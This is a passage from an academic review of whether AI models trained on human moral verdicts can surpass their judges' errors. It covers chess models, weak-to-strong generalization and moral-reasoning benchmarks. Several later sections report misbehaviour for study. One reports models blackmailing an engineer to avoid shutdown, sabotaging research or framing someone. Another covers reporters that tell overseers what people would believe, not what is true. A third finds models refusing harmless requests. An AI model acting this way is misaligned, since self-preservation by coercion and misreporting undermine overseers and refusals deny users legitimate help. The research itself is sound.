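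- **Ignorance:** give people different amounts of information about the patients and measure how their choices change.
- **Confusion:** describe patients by three, six or nine characteristics. If someone gives great weight to a characteristic only when there are nine, the longer description may have confused them.
- **Bias:** hide characteristics that most people agree should not matter, such as race and wealth. Because a postcode can reveal both, the researchers would also compare otherwise similar patients and correct any gap that remained.
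- **Order and wording:** learn how these influence people, and predict the verdict of someone who had seen both versions.

A developer could build such a predictor by recording each case and verdict together with the conditions under which the participant judged it. The model would learn, for instance, how the chance of choosing the younger patient depends on how much information the participant had. To predict an informed verdict on a new case, the developer would enter the case and set the information level to its highest value, even if nobody had studied that case in such detail.

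In the paper's example, the surgeon consults a system trained on his own verdicts in hundreds of earlier conflicts. If the system predicted that a better-informed, less biased version of himself would choose a different patient, he would have a reason to stop and think or ask for help, but the decision would remain his.

In 2018, Owain Evans and co-authors worked on the related problem of predicting people's slow, deliberate judgments from their quick ones. This has a similar appeal because quick judgments are cheap. A developer could collect them for every case, pay for slow judgments on a small sample, and learn how the two are related.

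Both approaches can predict improvements only as well as researchers have measured them. If the best-informed participants read for ten minutes, the data shows the effect of ten minutes of reading, and a prediction about a fully informed person goes beyond it. Researchers can check predicted slow judgments against real ones, but they have no fully impartial person whose verdicts they could compare with predicted ones. Slower judgments are also not always better. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers and others who were made to reflect took twice as long but were no less sensitive to the order of the cases.

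Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements. The kidney researchers count a shift as an improvement if the new information is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant. This test works well for a medical fact but less well for a patient's criminal record, because their participants disagreed about whether a record should matter. Some would see hiding it as correcting a bias, and others would see it as withholding a relevant fact.

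### Who certifies the judges

A developer who picks judges for giving the right verdicts must already know which verdicts are right. If she picks people she agrees with, the labels will mostly repeat her own opinions. Otherwise, she needs another sign of competence and a reason to think it makes verdicts more accurate.

Rawls thinks we can recognize competent judges without knowing what they will decide, and that we already do so when we want reasonable, impartial people to decide cases in which our own interests are at stake. Someone who still asks for a justification can consider the alternative, which is to trust judgments made in ignorance of the facts or under emotional duress. Rawls thinks it is too much to ask for more than this, because the rules for weighing scientific evidence have no deeper proof either.

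This answers the charge that Rawls's definition is circular, but the definition still rests on a moral assumption about who may judge. It requires a competent judge to consider other people's interests as carefully as their own. Most people today would accept that requirement, but someone who believed that nobles' interests matter more than peasants' would reject it, and Rawls could not defend it merely as a condition for finding out facts.

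It is also uncertain whether traits that help in other kinds of inquiry improve moral verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did better than other people on short problems with tempting wrong answers. That skill did not protect them from order or framing effects. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, suggest that moral expertise may not develop to a high standard because experts improve through accurate feedback, which moral judges don't get. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a member of an ethics committee may never learn whether a decision was right.

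Philosophers' opinions don't help much in deciding who counts as a competent judge. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. They also stand to gain from the answer, which Rawls would count against their opinion.

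Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, finds the results of Rawls's own use of the method more doctrinaire than a method that promises objectivity should have allowed, and traces the problem to the 1951 paper. The criticism has some basis, because Rawls proposed seven principles of justice in that paper without collecting any judgments from a panel, and illustrated only some of them, with the example of free speech. A developer who trained a model on a real panel's verdicts would avoid that shortcut, because the labels would come from the judges.

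She would still have chosen the panel. She could publish her criteria before seeing any verdicts and recruit several panels by different reasonable criteria, such as one of experienced mediators and one of ordinary people who did well on tests of open-mindedness. The choice of criteria would matter less where the panels agreed. Where they disagreed, she would have to decide which panel to trust, because more labels from each would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

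## Whether a learner can generalize past its teachers' errors

Even a well-chosen panel of judges will share some mistakes that stay in the labels, but a model trained on those labels may not learn the mistakes. A student who works through an algebra book with a few misprinted answers usually still learns the right method, because it is simpler than one that would reproduce the misprints and because the student already knows some arithmetic. The student then disagrees with the book where it is wrong. Optimists about verdict predictors hope that models will likewise depart from moral labels that are wrong.

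### The pattern behind the verdicts

Most everyday verdicts follow from a few general considerations, such as whether an act hurts someone or breaks a promise. A model that learns these will match most of the labels. To match the mistaken labels too, it has to learn an exception for each kind of mistake, and each exception improves its score only a little. A learner biased toward simple rules may learn the exceptions late or never. The simple Moral Machine model, for example, missed the players' prejudice against criminals.

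A language model has also trained on a great many arguments about right and wrong before it sees any labelled verdicts, so the labels only have to indicate which familiar idea, such as fairness, the developer wants it to apply. Labels with some mistakes in them can do that. If someone circles most of the misspelled words on a page but misses two and circles a correct one, a reader who knows English will still see that the circles mark spelling mistakes.

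The most ambitious argument is that a model might learn to make better moral judgments than the people it learned from, because doing so helps it predict what they say. A computer with unlimited power could predict people by simulating their brains, but any real model needs a shortcut, and the best one may be to treat what people say as a distorted version of better reasoning. To predict people's common wrong answer to 8 ÷ ½, for example, a model might first calculate the correct one. Similarly, the best way to predict human writing about ethics might be to work out what consistent, impartial reasoning implies and then adjust for self-interest, habit and upbringing. Developers might be able to bring out the model's better judgment by removing those adjustments.

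An accurate predictor adjusts its reasoning to match human errors, so its verdicts would still contain those errors even if better reasoning were one step in producing them. Developers would also have to find out whether the unadjusted reasoning was better. Suppose they isolated it, and it implied that human beings are too inconsistent to have much power over the future. That could be an insight people had missed or a neat principle pushed too far, and the principle's usefulness for predicting human writing wouldn't show which.

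Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is another reason for caution, because it shows that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest. But the theorem measures simplicity by the length of the shortest possible computer program. Training on human writing gives a model different tendencies, and an optimist can hope that these favour sensible explanations.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

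In chess, researchers can check whether a model has surpassed its teachers, because players have ratings and games have winners. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on games that people played on lichess.org in the first ten months of 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the text of a game. The researchers did not give the models the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and did not reward them for winning.

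The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model uses its probabilities to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives a move a probability of 30% plays it 30% of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above every player in their data. The 1500 model did not exceed the highest rating in its data.

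Zhang and colleagues prove that faithful copying cannot produce such a result. Suppose that k players are equally likely to have supplied the recorded move in any position. The best-fitting model matches the proportions in the data, so in effect it picks one of the k players at random for each move and plays what that player would have played. If R is the average quality of the moves, then

R(model) = [R(player 1) + R(player 2) + … + R(player k)] / k.

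A model that faithfully copies a mix of players performs at their average, so it can't play better than the best of them. The proof assumes that every player is equally represented in every position. If strong players supplied most of the moves in the positions they understood best, faithful copying might be enough to surpass the best player, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues leave to later work.

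Choosing the most likely move changes the result because it amounts to a vote among the players. For example, one of three players might always find the best move in the opening, another in the middle of the game and the third at the end, with each picking at random from 20 legal moves the rest of the time. In any position, the best move then has a probability of (1 + 1/20 + 1/20) / 3, or about 37%, and every other move has about 3%. A model that always plays the most likely move therefore plays the best one every time, while a model that copies the players does so 37% of the time, the same as each player if the three phases are equally long.

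As with moral labels, voting does harm when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into a trap, a model that always plays the most likely move will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering a model's temperature makes it better than its best teacher only if always playing the most likely move would outperform that teacher.

The measurements fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Weaker players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Blunders that differ from player to player are never the most likely move, so the model stops making them at low temperature.

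Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because the mistakes in its data were less varied. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the data with the 1000 limit and least in the data with the 1500 limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who sometimes errs at random, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who sometimes errs at random. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the diversity of the games while holding the players' strength fixed. A simulation gives it some support. Five artificial experts labelled data with slightly wrong versions of a true rule, and the model surpassed them when their versions differed a lot and the temperature was low.

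They also say that their models only removed errors, and that the results don't show that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves can find such solutions, because the rules of the game determine who won.

A verdict predictor that always outputs the verdict it rates most likely also takes a majority vote, which is why the majority predictor beat a single judge in the 1,000-case example. The chess study shows that this kind of gain can be large when teachers make different mistakes. Majority voting doesn't help with cases that most judges get wrong.

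### Weak supervisors and strong students

The chess models learned only from their teachers' games. A language model that learns from human verdicts has broader knowledge, which in some subjects may already exceed its judges' knowledge. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a more capable model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the term at OpenAI. They wanted to know what would happen when people train models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, they used a small model in place of the people:

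1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These labels contain its mistakes.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the large one the flawed labels had closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

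If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the copy, or 50%. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would score zero.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
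| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

A change to the training objective improved the results on the language tasks. For each example, the new penalty was

(1 − α) × (penalty against the supervisor's label) + α × (penalty against the student's own firm answer),

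with α as high as 0.75 for the largest students. The second term makes it cheaper for the student to disagree with its supervisor when it is confident. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, the collection that also supplied part of Delphi's training data. In one of them, the model judges whether a person's excuse is valid. People supplied the correct answers for these tasks, so a student that beat its supervisor had moved closer to human labels. That doesn't show that a model trained on human labels can do better than the humans. Burns and colleagues also point out that their large models had already trained on text by people who could do the tasks. No such text exists for abilities that people lack.

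### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited data, fitting the labels as well as possible, would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover a share of zero. Their students trained only briefly, on limited data. Many students with much weaker supervisors improved at first and then got worse, as though they had learned the intended task before they learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

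They also tested whether the kind of mistake matters. In one experiment, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used some of the information available to the student, so the student could imitate them exactly, and it did not improve substantially on them. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. A student trained on the randomly flipped labels was much more accurate than those labels. This is again the difference between shared and random error, except that here "shared" means that the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn.

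Another experiment made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. The average share recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to about 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term.

It seems encouraging that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although their greater capacity should have made copying easier. However, the supervisors were small language models, and the students had no special training in predicting what small language models get wrong, whereas the text that language models train on is full of human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so the results may be too optimistic about human supervisors.

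### The part of an error that a student can represent

Theorists have since worked out when a student can beat its teacher in simplified models. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Error here means average squared error, and misfit means the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's after the student has fitted the teacher's labels as closely as it can. If the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1.

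The result has a geometric explanation. Suppose everything the student could learn is a flat floor that contains the correct answer. The teacher's labels are a point above the floor, and the student's closest fit is the point directly below. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth equals the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth. The student's squared error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by the squared distance between them, so a student that could copy the teacher perfectly would not improve on it.

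The theorem assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and that, if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any mixture of them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe which errors the student keeps. They divide the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits everything in the representable part and drops the rest:

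student's error = floor + representable part of the teacher's error.

The floor is the error the student would have even with correct labels. It is zero if the student can represent the correct answer.

Suppose judges make two errors when they rate how wrong an act is. They rate harmful actions 2 points too high and harmful omissions 2 points too low, and they rate stories told in the first person 1 point too low and stories told in the third person 1 point too high. If the two features are unrelated and each divides the cases in half, the judges' average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Suppose also that the correct ratings depend on neither feature, and that every student can represent the features they do depend on.

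| What the student can represent | Student's error |
|---|---|
| Who is telling the story, but not action versus omission | 1 |
| Action versus omission, but not who is telling the story | 4 |
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 0 |

Every row of the table has the same labels and the same teacher accuracy. A student that can't tell actions from omissions drops the larger error and ends at 1, while one that can, but ignores the narrator, ends at 4. The most capable student in the table learns all of the teachers' errors.

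Failing to see a distinction helps a student only if the distinction doesn't matter. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a student that can't tell actions from omissions misses part of the truth, and its error has a floor above zero. In Li and Cai's example the floor is 2, so for the same teacher error of 5, the student's error can be 3, which is better than the teacher's, or 6, which is worse.

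The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best teacher. If the student can represent only 1 unit of a panel's error of 5, it learns better from that panel than from one with an error of 3 that it can represent completely. In Li and Cai's simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. Their theory covers students that learn linearly with squared error, and they tested it only on synthetic data.

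*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression with many variables, a student copies its teacher's error on whatever it learns and filters out the teacher's noise elsewhere. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a linear student of the same kind as its teacher outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because too few labels contain too little information and too many pass on the teacher's noise.

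Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a more favourable case, an idealized two-layer network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Apart from a constant factor, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01. They also find conditions under which the student improves less or not at all.

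### Supervisors who are wrong together

By comparing the ratings of several panels of judges, a developer can learn that some panels are wrong, but Li and Cai show that this doesn't reveal the error the panels have in common. Suppose three panels rate an act 1, 2 and 3. At least two of them must be wrong. If the correct rating is 2, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. If it is 4, their errors are −3, −2 and −1. The ratings are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which case is the true one.

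More cases don't show whether a student will be more accurate than its supervisor, because each new case has the same ambiguity. Li and Cai construct two imaginary worlds that differ only in the correct answers, so each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels gives an error 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 point higher in the other. Without any correct labels, every method of deciding whether the training helps has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds, however many unlabelled cases it uses.

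The remedy is to add some correct labels, which Li and Cai call anchors. The number needed depends on how much about the supervisors' errors is still unresolved, not on how complex the student is, so a small set may be enough. This helps in subjects where someone can look up the answer. For moral questions, the developer would need verdicts she has reason to trust on the cases where the panels may share a mistake. She might get some by the judges' own standards, for instance by asking the kidney surgeon again when he has slept and read the charts. But if a prejudice remains when judges are rested and informed, nobody could supply a correct label without first taking a side on the moral question.

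*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to predict when a weak supervisor's label is reliable from the supervisor's internal representations. This method is hard to apply to human judges because developers don't have access to their internal representations. The paper also reviews earlier findings that students trained on weak labels remain less accurate than students trained on correct ones. It cites theory that attributes this gap to systematic mistakes in the labels, which students inherit unless the structure of the data allows correction.

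### What a language model might inherit

In these theories, whether a student learns a shared moral bias depends mainly on whether it can represent the bias, and a language model surely can. Its training text contains many biased judgments, as well as psychologists' descriptions of the biases. If most of the judges call the vaccine wrong because it causes some deaths, the model can fit their judgments with the distinction it already has between causing and allowing deaths. A language model is therefore most like the student in the table that can represent both features and ends with an error of 5.

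I think the opposing reply is right that a language model represents moral reasoning too, but this isn't sufficient. Its training text also contains arguments against omission bias and prejudice, and the correct verdict may be as easy for it to represent as the biased one. In Li and Cai's formula, a student that can represent the correct answer has a floor of zero, but this ability doesn't remove any of the error it inherits. The labels are the correct ratings plus a bias, so a student that can represent both can fit the biased labels.

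An optimist therefore needs something that this theory leaves out, such as a preference for simple or familiar patterns, or training that stops before the student has fitted everything. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that training on flawed labels can make the right answers easier to read from a model. They fitted simple linear classifiers to a large model's internal state, using correct labels, and got 72% accuracy. When they first trained the model on a weak supervisor's labels, the same method got 78%. Fully training the model on correct labels gave 82%. The researchers still needed correct labels to read the answers from the model's internal state.

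The confidence term might also help with moral labels, if the model's confident answers are better than the judges'. But those answers also come from human writing. Where a prejudice is widespread in the text, the model may be more confident in it than a careful panel would be, and the term would then make the prejudice harder to correct.

### Reporting what is so or what a person would say

A model that can represent both the truth and people's opinions about it could answer a question with either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond that isn't there.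 A system that correctly predicts this false picture must, in some sense, contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera.

The owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. So they train a part of the system, which the report calls the reporter, on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

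- A **direct translator** converts what the system has worked out about the vault into an answer.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever people would be right. When a thief fools the camera guarding a diamond in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

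If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. For example, if people label 100 cases and get five wrong, a direct translator that gives the true answer a probability of 99% has a total cross-entropy loss of about 24, almost all of it from the five mistaken labels. A human simulator that gives the people's labels a probability of 99% has a loss of about 1.

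Removing the five mistaken cases makes the two penalties equal, so the remaining labels no longer distinguish the two reporters. Which one the training produces then depends on the learner's own tendencies, and Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which it would be. A developer who filters moral verdicts in the way Rawls suggests faces the same problem. Even if she keeps only sound verdicts, a model that reports what is right and a model that reports what her judges would say fit those verdicts equally well, and the two may still differ on the cases she removed.

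Burns and colleagues tested how well models trained on easy cases do on hard ones, using chess puzzles and language tasks, not moral cases. Models trained on correct answers to easy chess puzzles improved on the puzzles overall, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

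Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training produce a translator instead of a human simulator. People could set up the tampering themselves, so that the person who labels a case knows something that someone watching the video doesn't. But a human simulator could fit those labels too by imitating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still fail on tricks beyond human understanding. People could also use AI assistants to improve their understanding, but a system might still rely on facts that they had not grasped. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes inside the system. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the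 situations a person would consider possible.

The comparison with morality is imperfect because Christiano and colleagues consider only simple factual questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It is less clear what a direct translator would translate when the question is moral, since the model may represent what is right or only what various people think is right.

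The modest standard of moral error makes the comparison easier to apply because it concerns the judge herself. A model could have information about whether she would still call the vaccine wrong if she were informed, attentive and unbiased. A reporter could then give the verdict she would accept on reflection instead of the one she would give now. Where those verdicts differ, though, labels that record only what she says now would still favour the simulator.

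### What is right and what people do

Language models can already give different answers when asked what is right and when asked what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which someone witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary. The crimes had four levels of seriousness, with assaults ranging from a shove in a hallway to a beating that left the victim needing hospital care. The criminal was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. For each case, the researchers asked the models whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

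On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, but that people do it only about half the time. Their answers about people depended heavily on how close the witness was to the criminal. Asked about a witness whose best friend was burgling a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right but that people don't do it, because of loyalty. When asked what they themselves would do, the models chose reporting more than 90% of the time, in line with their answers about what is right.

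So a model can represent what people do without adopting it as a standard, which supports the optimists. But the study doesn't show where the answers about rightness came from. People also say that one should report serious crimes and then fail to report friends who commit them, so a model that had learned only what people say about right and wrong could give the same answers. Further training by developers may also have contributed. The researchers compared versions of an open model, OLMo, that had different kinds of later training. Their results suggest that such training can push models towards answers about how people ought to behave.

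The stricter answers are not necessarily better. The researchers worry that models that give loyalty so little weight may favor some cultures' values over others', since some traditions treat family duties as central to morality. They also did not measure what people do in these situations, so the figure of about half is only the models' prediction.

A more direct test of whether a model is a translator or a simulator would be to ask it both "Is this wrong?" and "Would most people call this wrong?" about cases in which people have a known bias, such as the vaccine case. A human simulator would give the same answer to both questions. If the model's answers differed, and its answer to the first was closer to what people accept after reflection, that would be evidence that its judgment goes beyond its teachers' verdicts.

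## Training on moral arguments and principles

Labelling a case "wrong" gives a model information about that case. Adding the principle that a patient's wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney also gives it information about many cases that nobody has labelled. Several research groups therefore train models on moral arguments, explanations and principles as well as on verdicts.

Training on reasons could lead a model to apply its judges' values to new cases. It could also let the model correct those values, which is a much stronger claim. If the judges agree that wealth shouldn't matter, the model might extend that principle and conclude that a hospital may not give a kidney to whoever offers the most money for a new wing. If the judges also approve of giving patients a higher place on the waiting list for donating generously to the hospital, a model that gave the principle more weight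 than this verdict would reject the verdict, as Rawls thought competent people sometimes do on reflection.

A model can extend mistaken values just as well as correct ones. A teacher in 1850 could have explained that a wife must obey her husband because he is the head of the household. A model that learned this reason would have applied it to property, travel and schooling, spreading the error to cases the teacher never considered. To correct its teachers, a model needs a better reason than theirs and has to follow it even when it contradicts their judgments.

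### Situations that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that AI systems need normative competence, the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons. Systems that carry out tasks on their own will meet far more kinds of situation than anyone can list in advance, and any written rules will be incomplete and ambiguous. He calls training on people's judgments about trolley cases one of the "obviously ludicrous" proposals of early machine ethics.

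An experiment by Lazar's group shows how a model that supports rules without regard to their reasons can fail to recognize when a rule doesn't deserve support. The researchers wrote requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and other requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and xAI's Grok was about equally willing to help with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished them better. Lazar attributes the GPT models' results to their training, not a lack of ability.

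Lazar distinguishes understanding reasons from acting on them, and admits his group has mostly studied understanding. He points out that people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy.

His standard for a good answer also limits how far a model could correct the people it learns from. Because people in liberal democracies disagree deeply about morality, he accepts an answer if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than scoring it against "objectively right" verdicts. This standard makes sense for a system that serves a divided public, but an abolitionist in a slave-owning society might have failed it. Lazar does expect a model to revise judgments that don't fit together, which could correct some mistakes.

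### Good conduct with and without the reasons

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested whether reasons help a model behave well in new situations. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this behavior.

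Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, where it was tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It gave in 22% of the time on average. They then generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

For the next dataset, the researchers gave a model extra instructions while it wrote the example answers. One version of the instructions told it to think carefully about the role of AI systems and to be open about its uncertainty. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the answers. In these answers, the assistant still resisted every temptation but more often explained its choice in terms of its ethics and values. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

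| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as released) | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and deliberates about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with deliberation | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

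In the "difficult advice" dataset (the last row of the table), the user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a norm would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice. Nothing in the dataset resembles an AI system deciding whether to blackmail someone, yet training on it worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. (The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, while its detailed comparisons imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

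The change is visible in the models' reasoning. In one scenario, a company is about to shut down an AI system whose goal is to serve American interests, and the system finds out that the employee in charge is having an affair. Before the advice training, models that chose blackmail often gave reasons, but bad ones. One called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because a shutdown would end its mission. After the training, a model weighed five options and rejected blackmail because coercing someone to preserve itself would be wrong even for a good goal.

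It is less clear which feature of the data caused the improvement. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the model was trained on answers that hadn't been rewritten, its rate was 19%. Those answers were also advice about dilemmas and presumably also gave reasons, so reasons alone can't explain the whole improvement. How well the answers expressed the constitution seems to have mattered more.

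Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution more directly. Before the usual training on conversations, they trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasoning as well as their actions. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers are unsure why the stories help, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough.

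These experiments are strong evidence that training on reasons can extend a model's values to new situations. What the model learned from giving advice in conversations carried over to a very different setting, in which it acted on its own with access to a company's email. The experiments don't test whether such training can correct mistaken values. The researchers counted an answer as good if it fitted the constitution, and counted conduct as bad if almost anyone would condemn it. A flaw in the constitution would have spread to the model in the same way, because the rewriting step would have made every answer express the flaw more clearly.

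### One method, three moral theories

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, show even more plainly that this kind of training works regardless of which values it spreads. They used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned as a utilitarian (produce the most good), a deontologist (do your duty) and a virtue ethicist (act as a good person would), and chose an action from each perspective. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

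An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories did not all agree, using 119 for training and another 50 for testing. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each of the three theories, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's typical words in its reasoning, up to 2 points. This bonus could not make up for choosing the other action, which earned at most 1 point in total, while the theory's action earned at least 3.

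The test prompts did not mention any theory. The researchers scored how strongly each model's choices favoured its theory over the other two. The three scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model chose the theory's action 90% of the time. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and never improved.

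These are each model's best scores during training, and the deontological model got worse after its peak, so they somewhat overstate how well the models did. An and Du also do not report results for a model trained on the chosen actions alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the reasoning contributed. Even so, two of the models applied a theory to dilemmas they had not seen. The soldier cannot both kill and spare his enemy, so at least one of the theories gives the wrong answer there, and the method had no way to favour the right one.

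### Philosophers' checklists

How well models already handle reasons matters if they are to learn from them. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 scenarios, ranging from whether to eat an unappetizing meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 points that a good analysis should include or avoid, and another expert reviewed it. Each point has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which points an analysis meets.

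The rubrics are meant to score reasoning regardless of its conclusion. To check this, experts wrote good analyses that argued for opposite answers to the same 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

The models tested, all from 2025, satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of the criteria about weighing considerations against one another. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and within several model families the smallest model did best. Chiu and colleagues concluded that progress in technical reasoning had not fully carried over to moral reasoning.

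Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute this. The philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays, and even an excellent essay won't mention everything on a checklist. So Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too, following the instructions the philosophers had received. On 100 cases, the checklists of three leading models contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

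The models also made points that the philosophers had not. Zhu and Lazar compared checklists from 11 models on 100 cases, chosen because the philosophers had seemed to contribute the most unique points there. They counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only a philosopher made. About 59% of the models' unique points were about practical framing, such as suggesting concrete steps, or about admitting uncertainty. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers contributed slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

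They then looked at the wording of the rubrics. The instructions had asked the philosophers for general points, but many of their points combined several requirements or required an answer to express an idea in a particular way. Language models rewrote 44% of them to be more general. Average scores rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten points.

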